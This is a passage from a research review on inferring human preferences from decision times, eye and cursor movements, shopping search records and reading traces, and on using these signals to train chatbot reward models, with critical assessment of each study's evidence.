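Kaufmann and colleagues first tried this on simulated data with 50 training comparisons. They divided the comparisons into five groups and gave each group its own speed, as if a different annotator had done each one. Adding times from a drift-diffusion model raised accuracy on new comparisons from 76.3 percent with choices alone to 77.7 percent. Adding less noisy times raised it from 76.9 to 80.8 percent. When they ignored the differences in speed and ranked all the drift-diffusion times together, accuracy fell to 69.9 percent, so adding times that are not comparable can make predictions less accurate than using choices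 alone.

They then used recorded times from MultiPref, a dataset in which 227 annotators judged about 10,000 pairs of chatbot answers. They sorted the judgments into eight bands by text length and compared times only within the same annotator and band. They trained reward models based on Llama 3.1 8B, an open language model from Meta, and tested them on RewardBench 2, a benchmark that checks whether a reward model gives better answers higher scores.

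| Information about preference strength | RewardBench 2 score |
|---|---|
| None (choices only) | 52.6% |
| Random rankings | 47.7% |
| Recorded times | 47.2% |
| Annotators' own labels, "clear" or "slight" | 53.2% |
| Agreement among four annotators | 55.6% |

The recorded times were no better than random numbers, and using them made the reward model about five points worse than ignoring them. The method itself can work on this dataset, since using agreement among annotators improved the score by three points.

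Kaufmann and colleagues suspect that the problem was the annotation form. The recorded times included the time annotators spent rating the strength of their preference, judging helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness, and giving reasons. MultiPref is therefore weak evidence about whether decision time alone would help. But developers who want to use times they already have may face the same problem, and none of the other machine-learning papers discussed here tested recorded times on chatbot answers.

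### When people have different preferences

A reward model is usually trained on choices from many people, and combining them can distort the estimate of their average preference. Suppose 70 percent of annotators prefer answer A with a drift of 1, 30 percent prefer B with a drift of 3, and everyone has a boundary of 1. The average preference is 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2, which favours B. But 62 percent of the choices are for A, and a Bradley–Terry model fitted to them would estimate the average at +0.24. Dividing the mean choice by the mean decision time gives +0.37, which is even further off. That formula holds only when everyone has the same drift.

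Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026) solve this in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* by giving fast choices more weight. They prove that exactly one smooth weighting function recovers the average drift for every mix of people. With a boundary of 1, a choice made after 0.2 units of time gets a weight of about 4, one made after 0.5 gets 1, and one made after 1 gets 0.16. The method doesn't require knowing who gave which answer. It estimates the boundary from the fastest responses, since cautious people rarely decide very quickly.

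Echenique and colleagues tested the method on simulated data and on 13,793 real choices, with recorded times, between a smaller reward today and a larger one up to a year later. They estimated each of the 98 participants' preferences from that person's choices, averaged the estimates, and tried to recover that average from anonymous samples. With 5,000 choices, the cosine similarity between their result and the average was about 0.998, where 1 means that the two give amount and delay the same relative importance. The Bradley–Terry model levelled off at 0.993 to 0.994. The angular error was therefore about 4 degrees instead of 6 or 7. The improvement is small, the task had only two attributes, and the researchers did not test whether the method predicted new choices better.

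The meaning of such an average is also disputed. Under Arrow's impossibility theorem, no voting rule based only on rankings can satisfy a few basic conditions of fairness and efficiency. Echenique and colleagues argue that decision times avoid this problem because they measure how strongly people feel. But the model measures drift relative to each person's noise, so someone who judges more consistently will appear to care more. The method also assumes that everyone has the same boundary. A hasty annotator would therefore have more influence on the average than a careful one with the same preferences, and an accidental click could count as an intense preference.

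Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, try to predict a new person's choices with a transformer, the type of network used in language models. It takes a few of the person's earlier choices as input and predicts the next one without further training. They prove that a simplified transformer given only choices has an error for some new people that no number of examples removes. Adding decision times removes the error, but the proof averages the times of many people with identical preferences, and a program with one new user wouldn't have those times.

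In their simulations, times raised the accuracy of GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, from 69.4 to 87.5 percent for people unlike those in the training data. For people like those in the training data, accuracy fell from 92.5 to 90.5 percent. Sun and colleagues also used real choices and times from 42 people who chose between food gambles, each of which gave them one of two foods at random. They trained GPT-2 on most of the participants and tested it on the others:

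| Earlier choices given | Accuracy for new people, choices only | Accuracy for new people, with times |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 58.1% | 60.5% |
| 8 | 62.5% | 66.7% |
| 16 | 63.1% | 70.5% |

This is the best machine-learning evidence that recorded times help, because the model predicted real choices by people it had not trained on. However, the sample was small, and the model also used each person's ratings of the foods.

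### Other reasons for a slow or fast answer

People may be slow because the text is long, because they are distracted or because they are careful by nature. The five methods deal with these problems differently:

| Method | Text length | Distraction | Motor delay | Caution and individual speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | No correction | No correction; they suggest eye tracking to find unreliable answers | Assumed constant and known, but ignoring it hardly changed the results | Studies one person at a time and assumes constant caution |
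| Sawarni and colleagues | No correction, though they note that the delay may depend on the text | Limits the effect of very long times | Small errors in the assumed delay have little effect | Assumes that everyone is equally cautious |
| Kaufmann and colleagues | Compares times within length bands | Uses only the order of times, so outliers matter less | Cancels out if it is similar within a group | Compares each annotator only with themselves |
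| Echenique and colleagues | No correction | Very slow answers get little weight | Left out of the main model, with a possible adjustment | Estimates one level of caution for everyone |
| Sun and colleagues | No correction | Averages over several people | Not modelled | Assumes one boundary for everyone |

Text length is probably the most serious problem when using decision time to judge how strongly people prefer one chatbot answer to another. Someone who reads 240 words a minute needs 50 seconds for an extra 200 words, which could easily hide a difference of a few seconds in how long they hesitate. Grouping answers by length reduces this problem, but people also skim some answers and reread others. Choosing between two snacks takes almost no reading, which may be one reason the evidence from food experiments is better.

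Distraction is harder to correct for because it can look the same as indecision. An annotator who answers a phone call halfway through can leave the same record as one who can't decide. Eye tracking could distinguish the two, but it would add expense to a measurement that is otherwise free.

Fast decisions can be misleading too. The traveller who sorts the page by price and books flight A without seeing the layover decides very quickly. All of these methods would tend to treat that speed as a sign of a strong preference for A, even if the traveller would have rejected A after seeing the layover.

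## Do search records improve estimates of what consumers want?

Market researchers estimate people's tastes from purchases and questionnaires, then check the estimates against what people choose next. They can test whether search records help by adding them to this data and seeing whether the predictions improve. In the most careful experiment of this kind, search records improved predictions only when combined with a good model of why people look where they do. On shopping sites, search records have mainly improved estimates of how tastes vary across a whole market.

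### Eye movements in a laptop questionnaire

Companies often measure preferences with choice-based conjoint analysis, a questionnaire in which people repeatedly choose between products that differ in a few attributes. In *A Bounded Rationality Model of Information Search and Choice in Preference Measurement*, Yang, Toubia and De Jong (2015) tracked people's eyes as they answered such a questionnaire. Each question showed four Dell laptops in a table with rows for processor speed, screen size, hard drive, Dell support, antivirus subscription and price. Participants at a European university answered 20 questions and also chose once from a set of eight laptops. One winner received a laptop they had chosen, plus the difference between its price and €800.

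The researchers recruited 120 people, but the eye tracker was near the end of its working life and lost data for 50 of them. The other 70 looked at about 70 percent of the 24 cells in each question, and looked again at 62 percent of the cells they had looked at.

Yang and colleagues wanted a model in which people look at a cell because its content might change their choice. Calculating the best sequence of looks was impractical, since a person may have seen any of 2²⁴, or nearly 17 million, combinations of cells. So Yang and colleagues started from directed cognition, the simple rule that Gabaix and colleagues had found to predict laboratory search better than the optimal strategy. Someone who follows this rule compares choosing now with looking at one more cell and then choosing. Gabaix and colleagues had also tested the rule on a Mouselab table in which each cell held an amount of money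 and each option was worth the sum of its cells.

A traveller who follows the rule can miss information that is useful only in combination. Suppose the traveller thinks flight A is worth $60 less than flight B. A good layover would add $40 to A's value and a bad one would subtract $40, and the same is true of its departure time. Neither detail alone could change the booking, so the traveller stops searching. But there is a 25 percent chance that both are good, which would make A better by $20. If each check costs $1, it would be worth checking the layover and, if it is good, the departure time too.

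In the laptop model, the value of looking at a cell is

*s* + average over the cell's possible contents of log(exp(*u*₁) + exp(*u*₂) + exp(*u*₃) + exp(*u*₄))

Here *u*₁ to *u*₄ are the values the person would put on the four laptops after seeing that content, and the logarithm is roughly the value of the best one. The term *s* is how pleasant or tiresome the look is, which can change with distance to the cell and with fatigue. The value of stopping and choosing laptop 1 is *u*₁. The probability of each action is proportional to the exponential of its value, as in Jeon and colleagues' method. The model also allows for forgetting and misreading. With the best-fitting learning speed, people are 87 percent sure of a cell's content after one look and 99 percent sure after two.

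Suppose two laptops seem equally good, each with a value of zero. If a cell is equally likely to raise or lower one laptop's value by 4 points, the average of the logarithm is 2.02. If another cell can change the value by only half a point, the average is 0.72. The person is more than three and a half times as likely to look at the first cell as at the second. A look is therefore evidence of how much an attribute matters, but not of which level the person prefers. Someone who wanted a slow processor would check processor speeds just as often as someone who wanted a fast one, and only their choices would show which they preferred.

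Yang and colleagues estimated each person's tastes from their answers to the first 8 to 16 questions and used the estimates to predict their answers to the last four. Predictions based on eye movements and 8 questions were about as accurate as those based on 12 questions alone, and adding eye movements to 12 questions worked about as well as using 16 without them. They also compared the full model with four simpler ones. The table shows the odds each model gave to the laptop the person chose, as a percentage of the full model's odds. The figures are calculated from the researchers' regressions for models trained on 12 questions.

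| Model | Uses eye movements | Odds on the chosen laptop |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | Yes | 100% |
| Choices only, as if people had read every cell | No | 83% |
| Choices only, leaving out cells people didn't look at | Yes | 65% |
| Looks and choices, but people don't expect a look to change their minds | Yes | 63% |
| Looks and choices, but people ignore the laptops when deciding where to look | Yes | 49% |

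Three of the four simpler models used the eye-tracking data and still did worse than the one that ignored it. The model in the table's third row shows how this can happen. If someone never looks at the antivirus row in a question, this model leaves antivirus out of that question, so the answer doesn't affect its estimate of how much they value antivirus. The full model treats skipping the row as evidence that antivirus matters little to them.

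This is good evidence about individuals, because the model estimated each person's tastes separately and predicted that person's later answers. But people gave those answers minutes later, in the same format. The choice among eight laptops was a weaker test. The full model did better there too, but 95 percent of people picked one of the same three laptops, so there was little variation to predict.

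Yang and colleagues also couldn't use the model to tell whether an individual reread a cell because they had forgotten it or because they cared about it, so they assumed that everyone learns at the same speed.

Using eye tracking to ask a quarter to a third fewer questions is useful if eye tracking is cheap. Yang and colleagues expected webcams to make it cheap, but Munoz and colleagues later found webcams less reliable with complex tables. A table of 24 cells may be too detailed for them.

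### What the cursor's path adds

Cursor movements are much cheaper to record. *Measuring the Factors Influencing Purchasing Decisions* (Fisher, 2023) used them to estimate when people begin to take a product's appeal and its price into account. In the first of three laboratory studies, 51 people bid for each of 40 snacks and then made 200 choices between two snacks at random prices from one cent to $3. The snacks and prices appeared only once the participant started moving the cursor. Fisher divided each movement into 101 steps and calculated how strongly its direction at each step depended on the difference in bids and the difference in prices. The starting time for appeal or price was the first step from which its effect stayed statistically significant until the end of the movement.

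On average, the snack's appeal began to affect the movement before its price did. This gap varied from person to person and explained a sizeable share of the differences in how often people paid more for the snack they preferred. Changing where the snacks and prices appeared on the screen altered the timing and the purchases. In the third study, describing a price as discounted made it affect the movement earlier and led more people to choose the cheaper option, although the amount they paid was the same.

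It is less clear that cursor movements contain information about tastes that the choices don't. The cursor's path ends at the chosen snack, so it isn't an independent forecast of the choice. If someone cares little about price, its effect on their cursor movements will be weak and take longer to become statistically significant, so a late starting time could partly reflect a low weight on price. Fisher also estimated the timing with a drift-diffusion model in which product and price start to affect the decision at separate moments. The results were similar, so a low weight on price probably doesn't fully explain the late starting times.

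Other studies also link cursor movements to choices. Stillman and colleagues (2020), whom Fisher cites, found that signs of conflict in the cursor's path predicted people's attitudes to risk better than decision times did. Fisher and Woolley, in *How Consumers Resolve Conflict over Branded Products*, found that brands typically begin to influence choices later than the product's other attributes do, and that this timing varies between people and affects what they choose. *Your computer mouse and your eye movements help predict your choices*, a summary from the journal OBHDP, describes two experiments in which gaze and cursor movements both predicted choices.

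### Why loyal customers may have mild preferences

A shop's website normally records which product pages people open. Morozov, Seiler and colleagues (2021), in *Estimation of Preference Heterogeneity in Markets with Costly Search*, used such records to challenge researchers' usual conclusion that customers who keep buying the same product strongly prefer it. A customer with only a slight preference may open that product's page first, find it good enough and never look at the others.

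An earlier draft by Dong, Morozov and colleagues (2018) gives the example of a shopper who likes product A 1 point more than product B. Each product's appeal also varies between occasions, with a standard deviation of 1 point, and the shopper can learn this part only by opening the product's page. If opening a page takes effort equivalent to half a point, the shopper opens A's page first and opens B's only when A is unusually disappointing.

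| Cost of opening a page | Opens B's page | Buys A | Preference for A that a researcher would infer by ignoring search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 76% | 1 point |
| 0.5 points | 12% | 91% | 1.93 points |
| 1 point | 3% | 97% | 2.77 points |

A second shopper with an equally mild preference for B would seem to prefer B just as strongly, so the researcher would conclude that tastes differ much more than they do. If everyone agrees on the best product and search is costly enough, everyone buys that product, and the researcher may make the opposite error of concluding that everyone has the same tastes.

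Morozov and colleagues measured the error from ignoring search, using data from an online retailer. A draft of their paper describes the data as a year of browsing at the Chinese online store of an international cosmetics chain. The draft's sample has 4,010 search sessions by 3,577 people, and every session ended with the person buying one of ten moisturisers. In 73 percent of the sessions, the buyer opened only one of the ten product pages. In the published paper, a model that ignored search overstated the spread of tastes for individual products by 53 percent. The draft's figure was 30 percent, so the direction of the error is more certain than its size.

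In the search model, every page takes a given person the same effort to open, so the order in which they open pages depends only on how much they expect to like each product. Researchers can therefore infer the person's tastes from the order, then use those tastes and the number of pages opened to infer how much effort search takes them.

Dong and colleagues argue that in this model the purchase adds little information about preferences once we know the search sequence, because generally liking a product has two opposing effects on whether someone buys it. Suppose someone opens the pages for products A, B and C, in that order. Liking A more in general would make them more likely to buy it. But if they usually like A a lot and still went on to B and C, they must have found something disappointing on A's page that day, which makes them less likely to buy it.

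If this is right, a search record can reveal more about tastes than a purchase does. But the model's predictions give some reason for doubt. Dong and colleagues fitted it to about half of the shoppers and predicted the behaviour of the other 1,777. It predicted each product's share of sales well, but it was less accurate about individual shoppers' repeat behaviour. Shoppers repeated their previous purchase 64 percent of the time, while the model predicted 55 percent. It also predicted that they would start their search with the same product as last time in 79 percent of cases, but they did so in only 69 percent. The model has no term for habit, which may be part of what is missing.

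Search costs may also matter less in other markets. Sullivan studied web browsing for contact lenses and found that people consider few sellers mainly because they see real differences between sellers.

### What the runner-up reveals

A purchase shows only a shopper's first choice. Economists have long valued surveys that also ask for the second choice, because the similarities between the two show what the person was looking for. Honka, Seiler and Ursu (2023) argue in *Consumer Search*, a review of research on behaviour before purchases, that search records can be used in the same way. Suppose a traveller booked a $390 flight with a short layover. If they had also opened another flight with a short layover but a quite different price, layovers probably mattered to them. If they had instead opened another $390 flight with a long layover, it is more likely that price did.

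This works only for attributes that people can see before they click. If the layover appears only on the details page, it can't be the reason someone opened that page. The pages must also be equally easy to open, or the person may have chosen the second one because it was the most convenient.

Honka and colleagues cite evidence that the products a person inspects tend to have similar features. They also describe a study by Armona, Lewis and Zervas, who used search records to discover features of hotels that no database lists. If people often look at the same two hotels, their model gives both a high value on a hidden characteristic that some travellers like. The researchers then added these characteristics to an ordinary demand model.

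Amano, Rhodes and Seiler took a more flexible approach with data from an online home improvement retailer. For every pair of products, they estimated how strongly a shopper's interest in one goes with interest in the other. A shop with 1,000 products has 499,500 pairs to estimate, whereas ten hidden characteristics for each product would require only 10,000 numbers. Hidden characteristics are therefore more practical for a large shop, but they may miss connections between particular products.

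Both methods are mainly useful for estimating substitution, meaning which product customers would buy if their first choice became more expensive. The estimates could reflect the website's design rather than customers' tastes if the site encourages people to view certain products together, for example by linking them.

### Whole markets and single shoppers

Search records far outnumber purchases. Honka and colleagues cite about 9.5 searches for every purchase in a clothing dataset and 45 in a mobile app that sells shoes. But the average shopper inspects only 1.4 products in the cosmetics data, 1.7 for home improvement products and 1.9 for shoes. Many of the extra records must therefore come from people who bought nothing.

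A retailer can combine thousands of these short records to get a good estimate of what consumers in the market want, but an agent that serves one person has much less data. In the moisturiser data, only 10 percent of people bought more than once during the year. Most buyers opened only one page, so their records don't show a second choice. An estimate of one such person's tastes therefore depends heavily on other people's typical tastes.

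Some studies do report better estimates for individual shoppers. According to Honka and colleagues, the published moisturiser study found that search data made estimates of each person's tastes precise enough to raise the expected profit from personalised prices by 9 percent. In the draft, the profits were calculated from the search model rather than by testing the prices on customers, so gains of this kind depend on the model being right.

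Honka and colleagues also describe a study by Jiang and colleagues (2021) of people who left a website without buying. Knowing which products these people had viewed was more useful than knowing their demographic details for deciding how to win them back.

Padilla and colleagues (2019) studied flights, where past purchases can be a poor guide to what someone wants now because the same person may travel for work one week and for pleasure the next. Adding people's search queries and the products they viewed improved predictions of whether they would buy and what kind of flight they would choose. This is probably the most relevant result for a booking agent, since searches contain information about the current trip that past bookings can't.

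Sorting and filtering also provide information about individuals. Chen and Yao (2017) built these actions into a search model, reasoning that someone who sorts by price probably cares a lot about price. The traveller who sorts by price and books the first result is an example.

### What the estimates assume

Most of these models rely on Weitzman's rule. *The Sequential Search Model* (Ursu, Seiler and Honka, 2023) lists three assumptions behind it: that shoppers know how the quality of products varies, that opening a product's page tells them everything that matters about it, and that learning about one product tells them nothing about the others. The first is doubtful for someone who has never bought a laptop. The third fails if a traveller finds that one flight excludes baggage and guesses that the airline's other flights do too. Researchers often also have to fix in advance how much tastes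 vary before and after a page is opened, so they can't express the cost of search in dollars.

To infer taste from the order of search, researchers also have to assume that shoppers chose what to look at because they expected to like it. A product's position on the page can violate this assumption. Honka and colleagues describe a test by Ursu (2018), who found that a product's rank in a list affected whether people opened its page but not whether they bought it afterwards. Models should therefore treat rank as a difference in the effort of looking at a product. Leaving rank out would make people appear to prefer whatever is at the top. Shops also tend to put better products higher, so researchers need some random variation in the order to measure the effect of rank.

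Advertising creates a similar problem. In *Online Advertising as Passive Search*, Ursu, Simonov and An (2023) found that more than half of all arrivals at clothing websites came from clicks on advertisements. A person who clicks on an advertisement has shown some interest, but didn't choose which product to see or when to see it. Researchers who model the visit as a deliberate search could attribute the advertiser's decisions to the shopper's taste.

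Recent work has made search models much easier to use. Wei and Jiang (2025), in *Pre-Training Estimators for Structural Models*, simulated about a million datasets from a search model with known tastes and search costs. They then trained a neural network to estimate those tastes and costs from patterns in the data, such as how much more often people click on cheap products. On 12 real datasets, the network produced estimates similar to the standard method's in seconds, which was 1,000 to 10,000 times faster. On simulated choices, where the true values were known, it was at least as accurate as the standard method.

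The network speeds up the calculation, but it always uses the same search model, and speed doesn't make the assumptions more realistic. It also estimates one set of tastes for all shoppers. Information about a particular person, such as their purchase history, changes only the estimate of how inclined they are to buy nothing. The network can therefore help a retailer understand its market, but in its current form it can't show an agent how one customer's tastes differ from another's.

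*A Method to Estimate Discrete Choice Models* (Abaluck, Compiani and Zhang, 2025) gives conditions under which choices reveal preferences without search records, even if people don't know every attribute of the products. In a laboratory experiment, the paper's method successfully forecast how people would respond on average to new information. In data from the travel site Expedia, it identified which attribute people couldn't see immediately in the search results. A travel company with many bookings may therefore be able to learn from choices alone that a hidden attribute matters to its customers. However, an agent could not use the method to learn whether a particular traveller saw the layover before booking flight A.

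## Do reading traces improve the training of language models on human preferences?

Chatbot developers rarely find out whether a user liked an answer. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that only 1 to 3 percent of users click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. Users also seldom click links in a chatbot's answer, so developers lack the click data that search engines have learned from for decades. But everyone who reads an answer on a screen scrolls, points and looks, and a program can record these actions without asking for feedback.

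A reward model could take a reading trace as an extra input when it predicts which of two answers a person preferred. The trace might also show how sure an annotator was, which annotators were careless, or which words in an answer mattered most. There is little evidence for these uses so far, and most of it concerns the choice the person was making during the recording.

### Traces of conversations with chatbots

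Chang and colleagues hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to question chatbots about topics they had heard of but did not know well. In about half of the tasks, the worker saw two answers to each question side by side, from different models such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek V3, and marked the better one. In the rest, the worker saw one answer at a time. The website logged the cursor's position about ten times a second, along with an estimate of gaze from WebGazer, the webcam program. The dataset, called IFLLM, has 1,336 interactions from 59 workers, including 695 side-by-side comparisons.

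The researchers turned each trace into a set of features, such as how long the cursor and the gaze stayed on each answer and how far down the worker read. They then used a random forest, which combines the votes of many simple decision trees, to predict from these features which answer the worker preferred. They tested it by five-fold cross-validation, which meant training it on four fifths of the comparisons, testing it on the remaining fifth, and repeating this until every comparison had been used for testing.

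| Information used | Model | Preferences predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Claude Sonnet 4.6, without training | 53% |
| Text | ModernBERT, a small language model | 55% |
| Text and 50 selected features | ModernBERT | 59% |
| All features | Random forest | 61% |
| 50 selected features | Random forest | 64% |
| Selected features without gaze | Random forest | 63% |
| Selected features without mouse | Random forest | 61% |

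Chang and colleagues emphasise the rise from 55 to 64 percent, but the second figure is probably too high. To select the 50 features, they trained a random forest on all the data and kept the features it relied on most. The selection therefore depended partly on the comparisons they later used as tests. A useless feature that happened to match the answers in those comparisons had a good chance of being selected, and would then seem useful. The random forest with all the features, without this selection, reached 61 percent.

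Even the remaining gain of about six points comes from comparing two different types of model. Adding the selected features to ModernBERT's text input raised its accuracy by three to four points. With 695 comparisons, each accuracy percentage has a margin of error of almost four points either way.

It is unclear how well the method would work for new users. Chang and colleagues don't report keeping each worker's comparisons together in one fold, and 27 workers did 80 percent of the tasks, so the random forest may have learned the habits of the same people whose preferences it then had to predict. Adding an input that showed which of the five most active workers had made a comparison didn't help, which is some evidence that this wasn't a large advantage. Traces probably contain information about the current preference that the text doesn't, but the size of the gain is uncertain, especially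 for new users.

Much of the information came from scrolling. A long answer overflowed its box, so the worker had to move the cursor there to read on, and the further workers read an answer, the more likely they were to prefer it. The cursor's position closely followed the gaze with medium and long answers, but the two were only weakly related with short ones, where the random forest relied more on gaze. A chat page that scrolls as a whole wouldn't require the reader to point at one answer, so the cursor's position might be less informative there.

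Some of the features cover the whole record, including the time when the worker was marking the preference. The program may therefore have learned partly from the cursor moving towards the answer the worker had already chosen.

### From predicted preferences to a better chatbot

Chang and colleagues used the predicted preferences to train eight small language models with a version of direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO makes a model more likely to write the preferred answer in each pair and less likely to write the rejected one. This version gives more weight to labels that the reward model predicts with high confidence. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini then compared the answers each model gave to 300 questions before and after this training, and scored them from 1 to 10.

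| Source of the labels | Average gain in score | New answer better | Old answer better |
|---|---|---|---|
| The workers' own labels | 0.11 | 49.5% | 46.3% |
| ModernBERT, text only | 0.12 | 49.4% | 45.5% |
| ModernBERT, text and traces | 0.20 | 50.7% | 45.0% |
| Random forest, without gaze | 0.35 | 53.5% | 42.0% |
| Random forest, without mouse | 0.11 | 48.7% | 46.7% |
| Random forest, mouse and gaze | 0.19 | 50.1% | 45.9% |

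The gain of 0.35 is almost three times the gain from text alone, and with standard errors of about 0.05, it is unlikely to be due to chance in the choice of questions. Mouse data did better than text for six of the eight models. The new answers were about 11 percent shorter than the old ones, so the judge wasn't simply favoring longer answers.

However, adding gaze cut the gain to 0.19, which is statistically indistinguishable from the result for text. This is surprising because the reward model with both signals was more accurate. Chang and colleagues suspect that it learned from noise in the webcam data. Alternatively, 0.35 may be partly luck, since it is the best of four results that used traces. A second dataset would help decide between these explanations.

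It is also odd that training on the guesses of a program that matches the workers' labels 63 percent of the time worked better than training on the labels themselves. Chang and colleagues point out that they had to use ordinary DPO for the human labels because those came without a measure of confidence. But the text-based reward model did supply a measure of confidence, and its gain was only 0.12. A more direct test would train on the workers' own labels and use the traces only to weight each label.

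A language model judged all these comparisons. As a check, the researchers had people rate one model's answers to 30 questions, with two raters for each answer. Training with mouse and gaze data raised the overall quality rating by 0.38 points. Training with text lowered it by 0.05 points according to one table in the paper and by 0.41 according to another. Traces did better than text in either case, but the check was small and didn't cover the version that used only mouse data. No person has rated the answers behind the figure of 0.35.

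### Reading out a choice and predicting a new one

The accuracy figures for IFLLM measure how well a program can predict a decision from a trace recorded during that same decision. Predicting a new choice is harder, because the trace must contain information that remains true when the options change. For example, if the traveller's cursor rests on flight B's booking button for half a second before the click, a program that sees this could predict the booking almost perfectly, but it would learn little that helps it choose a flight for the same person next month.

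An experiment with images shows how much predictions from gaze can depend on the last moment before a choice. In *Gaze Patterns Predict Preference and Confidence in Pairwise AI Image Evaluation*, Papadopoulos, Navaneethan and colleagues (2026) had 30 people each judge 60 pairs of AI-generated images while a laboratory eye tracker recorded their gaze. Participants saw both images and the prompt at once, pressed a key for the image they preferred, and rated their confidence. The researchers kept each person's trials in a single fold, so their program always made predictions about people whose data had not been used to train it.

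The location of the last fixation alone predicted the choice 76 percent of the time. All 23 gaze features together predicted it 75 percent of the time, and 68 percent of the time (confidence interval 61 to 74) when the location of the last fixation was left out. The first fixation did not predict the choice.

Papadopoulos and colleagues take the 68 percent as evidence that people's gaze shows their preference throughout the trial. But the total looking times could favour the chosen image even if people looked at both images equally until the last second before the key press. On average, people looked at the chosen image for 2.30 seconds and at the other for 2.13, a difference of 0.17 seconds. In the last second, the chosen image's share of the looking time rose from about 50 to 80 percent, which would produce a difference of about 0.3 seconds if people spent that whole second looking at the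 images.

Reading traces can still be useful when nobody gives a label. Suppose a program infers labels from them that are right 61 percent of the time, and its errors are random. If we score a preference for the first answer as +1 and for the second as −1, the average of the inferred labels will be 2 × 0.61 − 1 = 0.22 times the average of the true ones. When opinion is nearly evenly divided, inferred and true labels are about equally noisy, so we need about 1 / 0.22², or 21, inferred labels to learn as much as from one real label. If 3 percent of users rate an answer, about 32 do not for each one who does. The labels inferred for those 32 could then add more information than the one rating contains.

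This argument assumes that the errors are random. If the program tends to treat slow reading of a difficult answer as a sign of liking it, more data will only make developers more confident in the mistake. The argument also assumes that people compare two answers, which they rarely do in ordinary use. When the workers in Chang and colleagues' study rated single answers from 1 to 5, the random forest explained only about 5 percent of the variation in their ratings. The researchers think this is partly because workers use the scale differently from one another and rarely change their score within a session.

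A reward model that depends on traces also can't replace an ordinary one. An ordinary reward model can score millions of new answers without human involvement, but Chang and colleagues note that theirs needs someone to read each new answer first. Their model is better understood as a way to label answers that people have already read. The training experiment did test the chatbots on new questions, but another model judged the results, so the experiment didn't test whether the chatbots had learned what any particular worker liked. None of the experiments in this section used a person's recorded trace to predict a different choice by the same person.

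A trace used only to help with the current task doesn't need to predict anything later. *GazeSummary* (2026) describes a system that gives a language model a record of what someone looked at in a text, so it can tailor a summary to them. Readers found these summaries more useful than ones based on the text alone. Marking the important paragraphs by hand took more effort and was about equally useful, but most participants still ranked it first overall because it gave them more control.

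### Weighting and filtering labels

Papadopoulos and colleagues think it is too early to train reward models on gaze without labels, and that gaze is more promising as a measure of annotators' confidence. Two annotators may both choose the first image, one after careful comparison and the other more or less at random, but ordinary training treats their labels the same.

A developer who knew how reliable each label was could use that knowledge directly. If a label is right with probability *q*, the Bradley–Terry model implies that the difference between the scores of the two answers should be

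score difference = log(*q* / (1 − *q*))

The difference should be about 2.2 points for a label that is 90 percent reliable but only 0.4 for one that is 60 percent reliable, so the doubtful label has much less effect on the reward model. A developer could also discard doubtful labels or ask a second person to check them.

To test whether gaze could supply this information, Papadopoulos and colleagues tried to separate trials in which people reported high confidence from the rest:

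| Information used | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (always guess "not confident") | 55.0% |
| Response time | 58.1% |
| All gaze features | 62.4% |
| Number of switches between the images | 66.1% |

People switched more often when they were unsure, and not only because they took longer. They made 0.38 switches per second in low-confidence trials and 0.31 in high-confidence ones.

Switching has a smaller advantage over response time on another measure, the probability that a program ranks a randomly chosen confident trial above an uncertain one. This probability was 0.70 for switching and 0.66 for response time. The researchers also picked switching as the best single feature after trying the others on the same data, which may slightly overstate how well it performs. An eye tracker is a lot of equipment for an improvement of that size, especially since annotators can report their confidence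 by pressing one more key.

It is also uncertain how much a reward model would improve with data on annotators' confidence. Papadopoulos and colleagues didn't train a reward model. In the experiment by Kaufmann and colleagues, annotators reported how clear their preferences were, but using these reports barely improved the reward model.

PreferRead, the dataset in which people uncovered blurred text with the cursor, relates reading to agreement between annotators. de Langis and colleagues recruited 300 people to compare 1,000 pairs of chatbot answers, with three people judging each pair. Agreement was low, at 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The annotators matched the dataset's original labels only 59 percent of the time.

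In 54 percent of trials, people returned to something they had already read. They reread the answer they chose in 38 percent of trials and the one they rejected in 25 percent. Of those who reread anything, 74 percent finished by reading the answer they chose, perhaps as a last check. Annotators who agreed with each other reread more often, while those who disagreed switched between the two answers more often, read more slowly and took longer paths through the text.

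These results make it hard to write a simple rule for filtering annotators. De Langis and colleagues suggest flagging people who reread repeatedly as possibly unsure, but rereading in general was associated with agreement. A filter would have to distinguish hesitation from a final check, and both involve returning to an answer.

The differences are also small. Annotators who disagreed moved between parts of the text 2.56 times on average, compared with 2.42 for those who agreed. Given how much this number varies, a randomly chosen annotator from the first group would have moved more often than one from the second only about 54 percent of the time. Unusually fast reading may be a better reason to check someone's work. Disagreement doesn't prove a label is wrong, since two careful readers may want different things from a chatbot. A developer who removed labels associated with disagreement might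 remove some preferences along with the errors.

### Finding the words that mattered

A label applies to a whole answer, even if the annotator read only part of it. In PreferRead, people skipped an average of 22 words in the answer they rejected and 16 in the one they chose, mostly towards the end. If the last paragraph of a rejected answer contained excellent advice, the label would count against that advice although the annotator may never have seen it. A reading trace could show the developer which parts the annotator read, and therefore which parts the label reflects. This may be the most straightforward use of a trace, because it doesn't require interpreting why someone looked at a passage for a long time.

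The words that people did read are harder to use. In one example from PreferRead, an annotator lingered on the strange claim that mayonnaise is "used as a weapon" and then chose the answer that contained it. The claim is unlikely to be why they chose that answer.

People may spend more time on each word of a worse answer. In *OASST-ETC Dataset*, Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025) recorded the gaze of 24 people in a laboratory as they read two answers to a prompt, one after the other, and picked the better one. Readers spent longer per word on the answers they rejected, by about a fifth of a standard deviation. By contrast, people in the image study, and on the whole in IFLLM, spent more time on what they preferred.

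The results may be compatible, because the preferred answers in OASST-ETC were longer and so could take more time in total but less time per word. Someone may also slow down because a sentence is confusing. A developer who treats reading time as approval therefore has to choose between total time and time per word, and could count longer reading as approval when it indicates the opposite.

In OASST-ETC, "preferred" refers to labels that volunteers gave when the answers were first collected. The laboratory readers' own choices matched those labels in only 58 percent of trials. The result therefore describes how people read answers that others had ranked higher or lower, and is weak evidence of how they read the answers they liked themselves.

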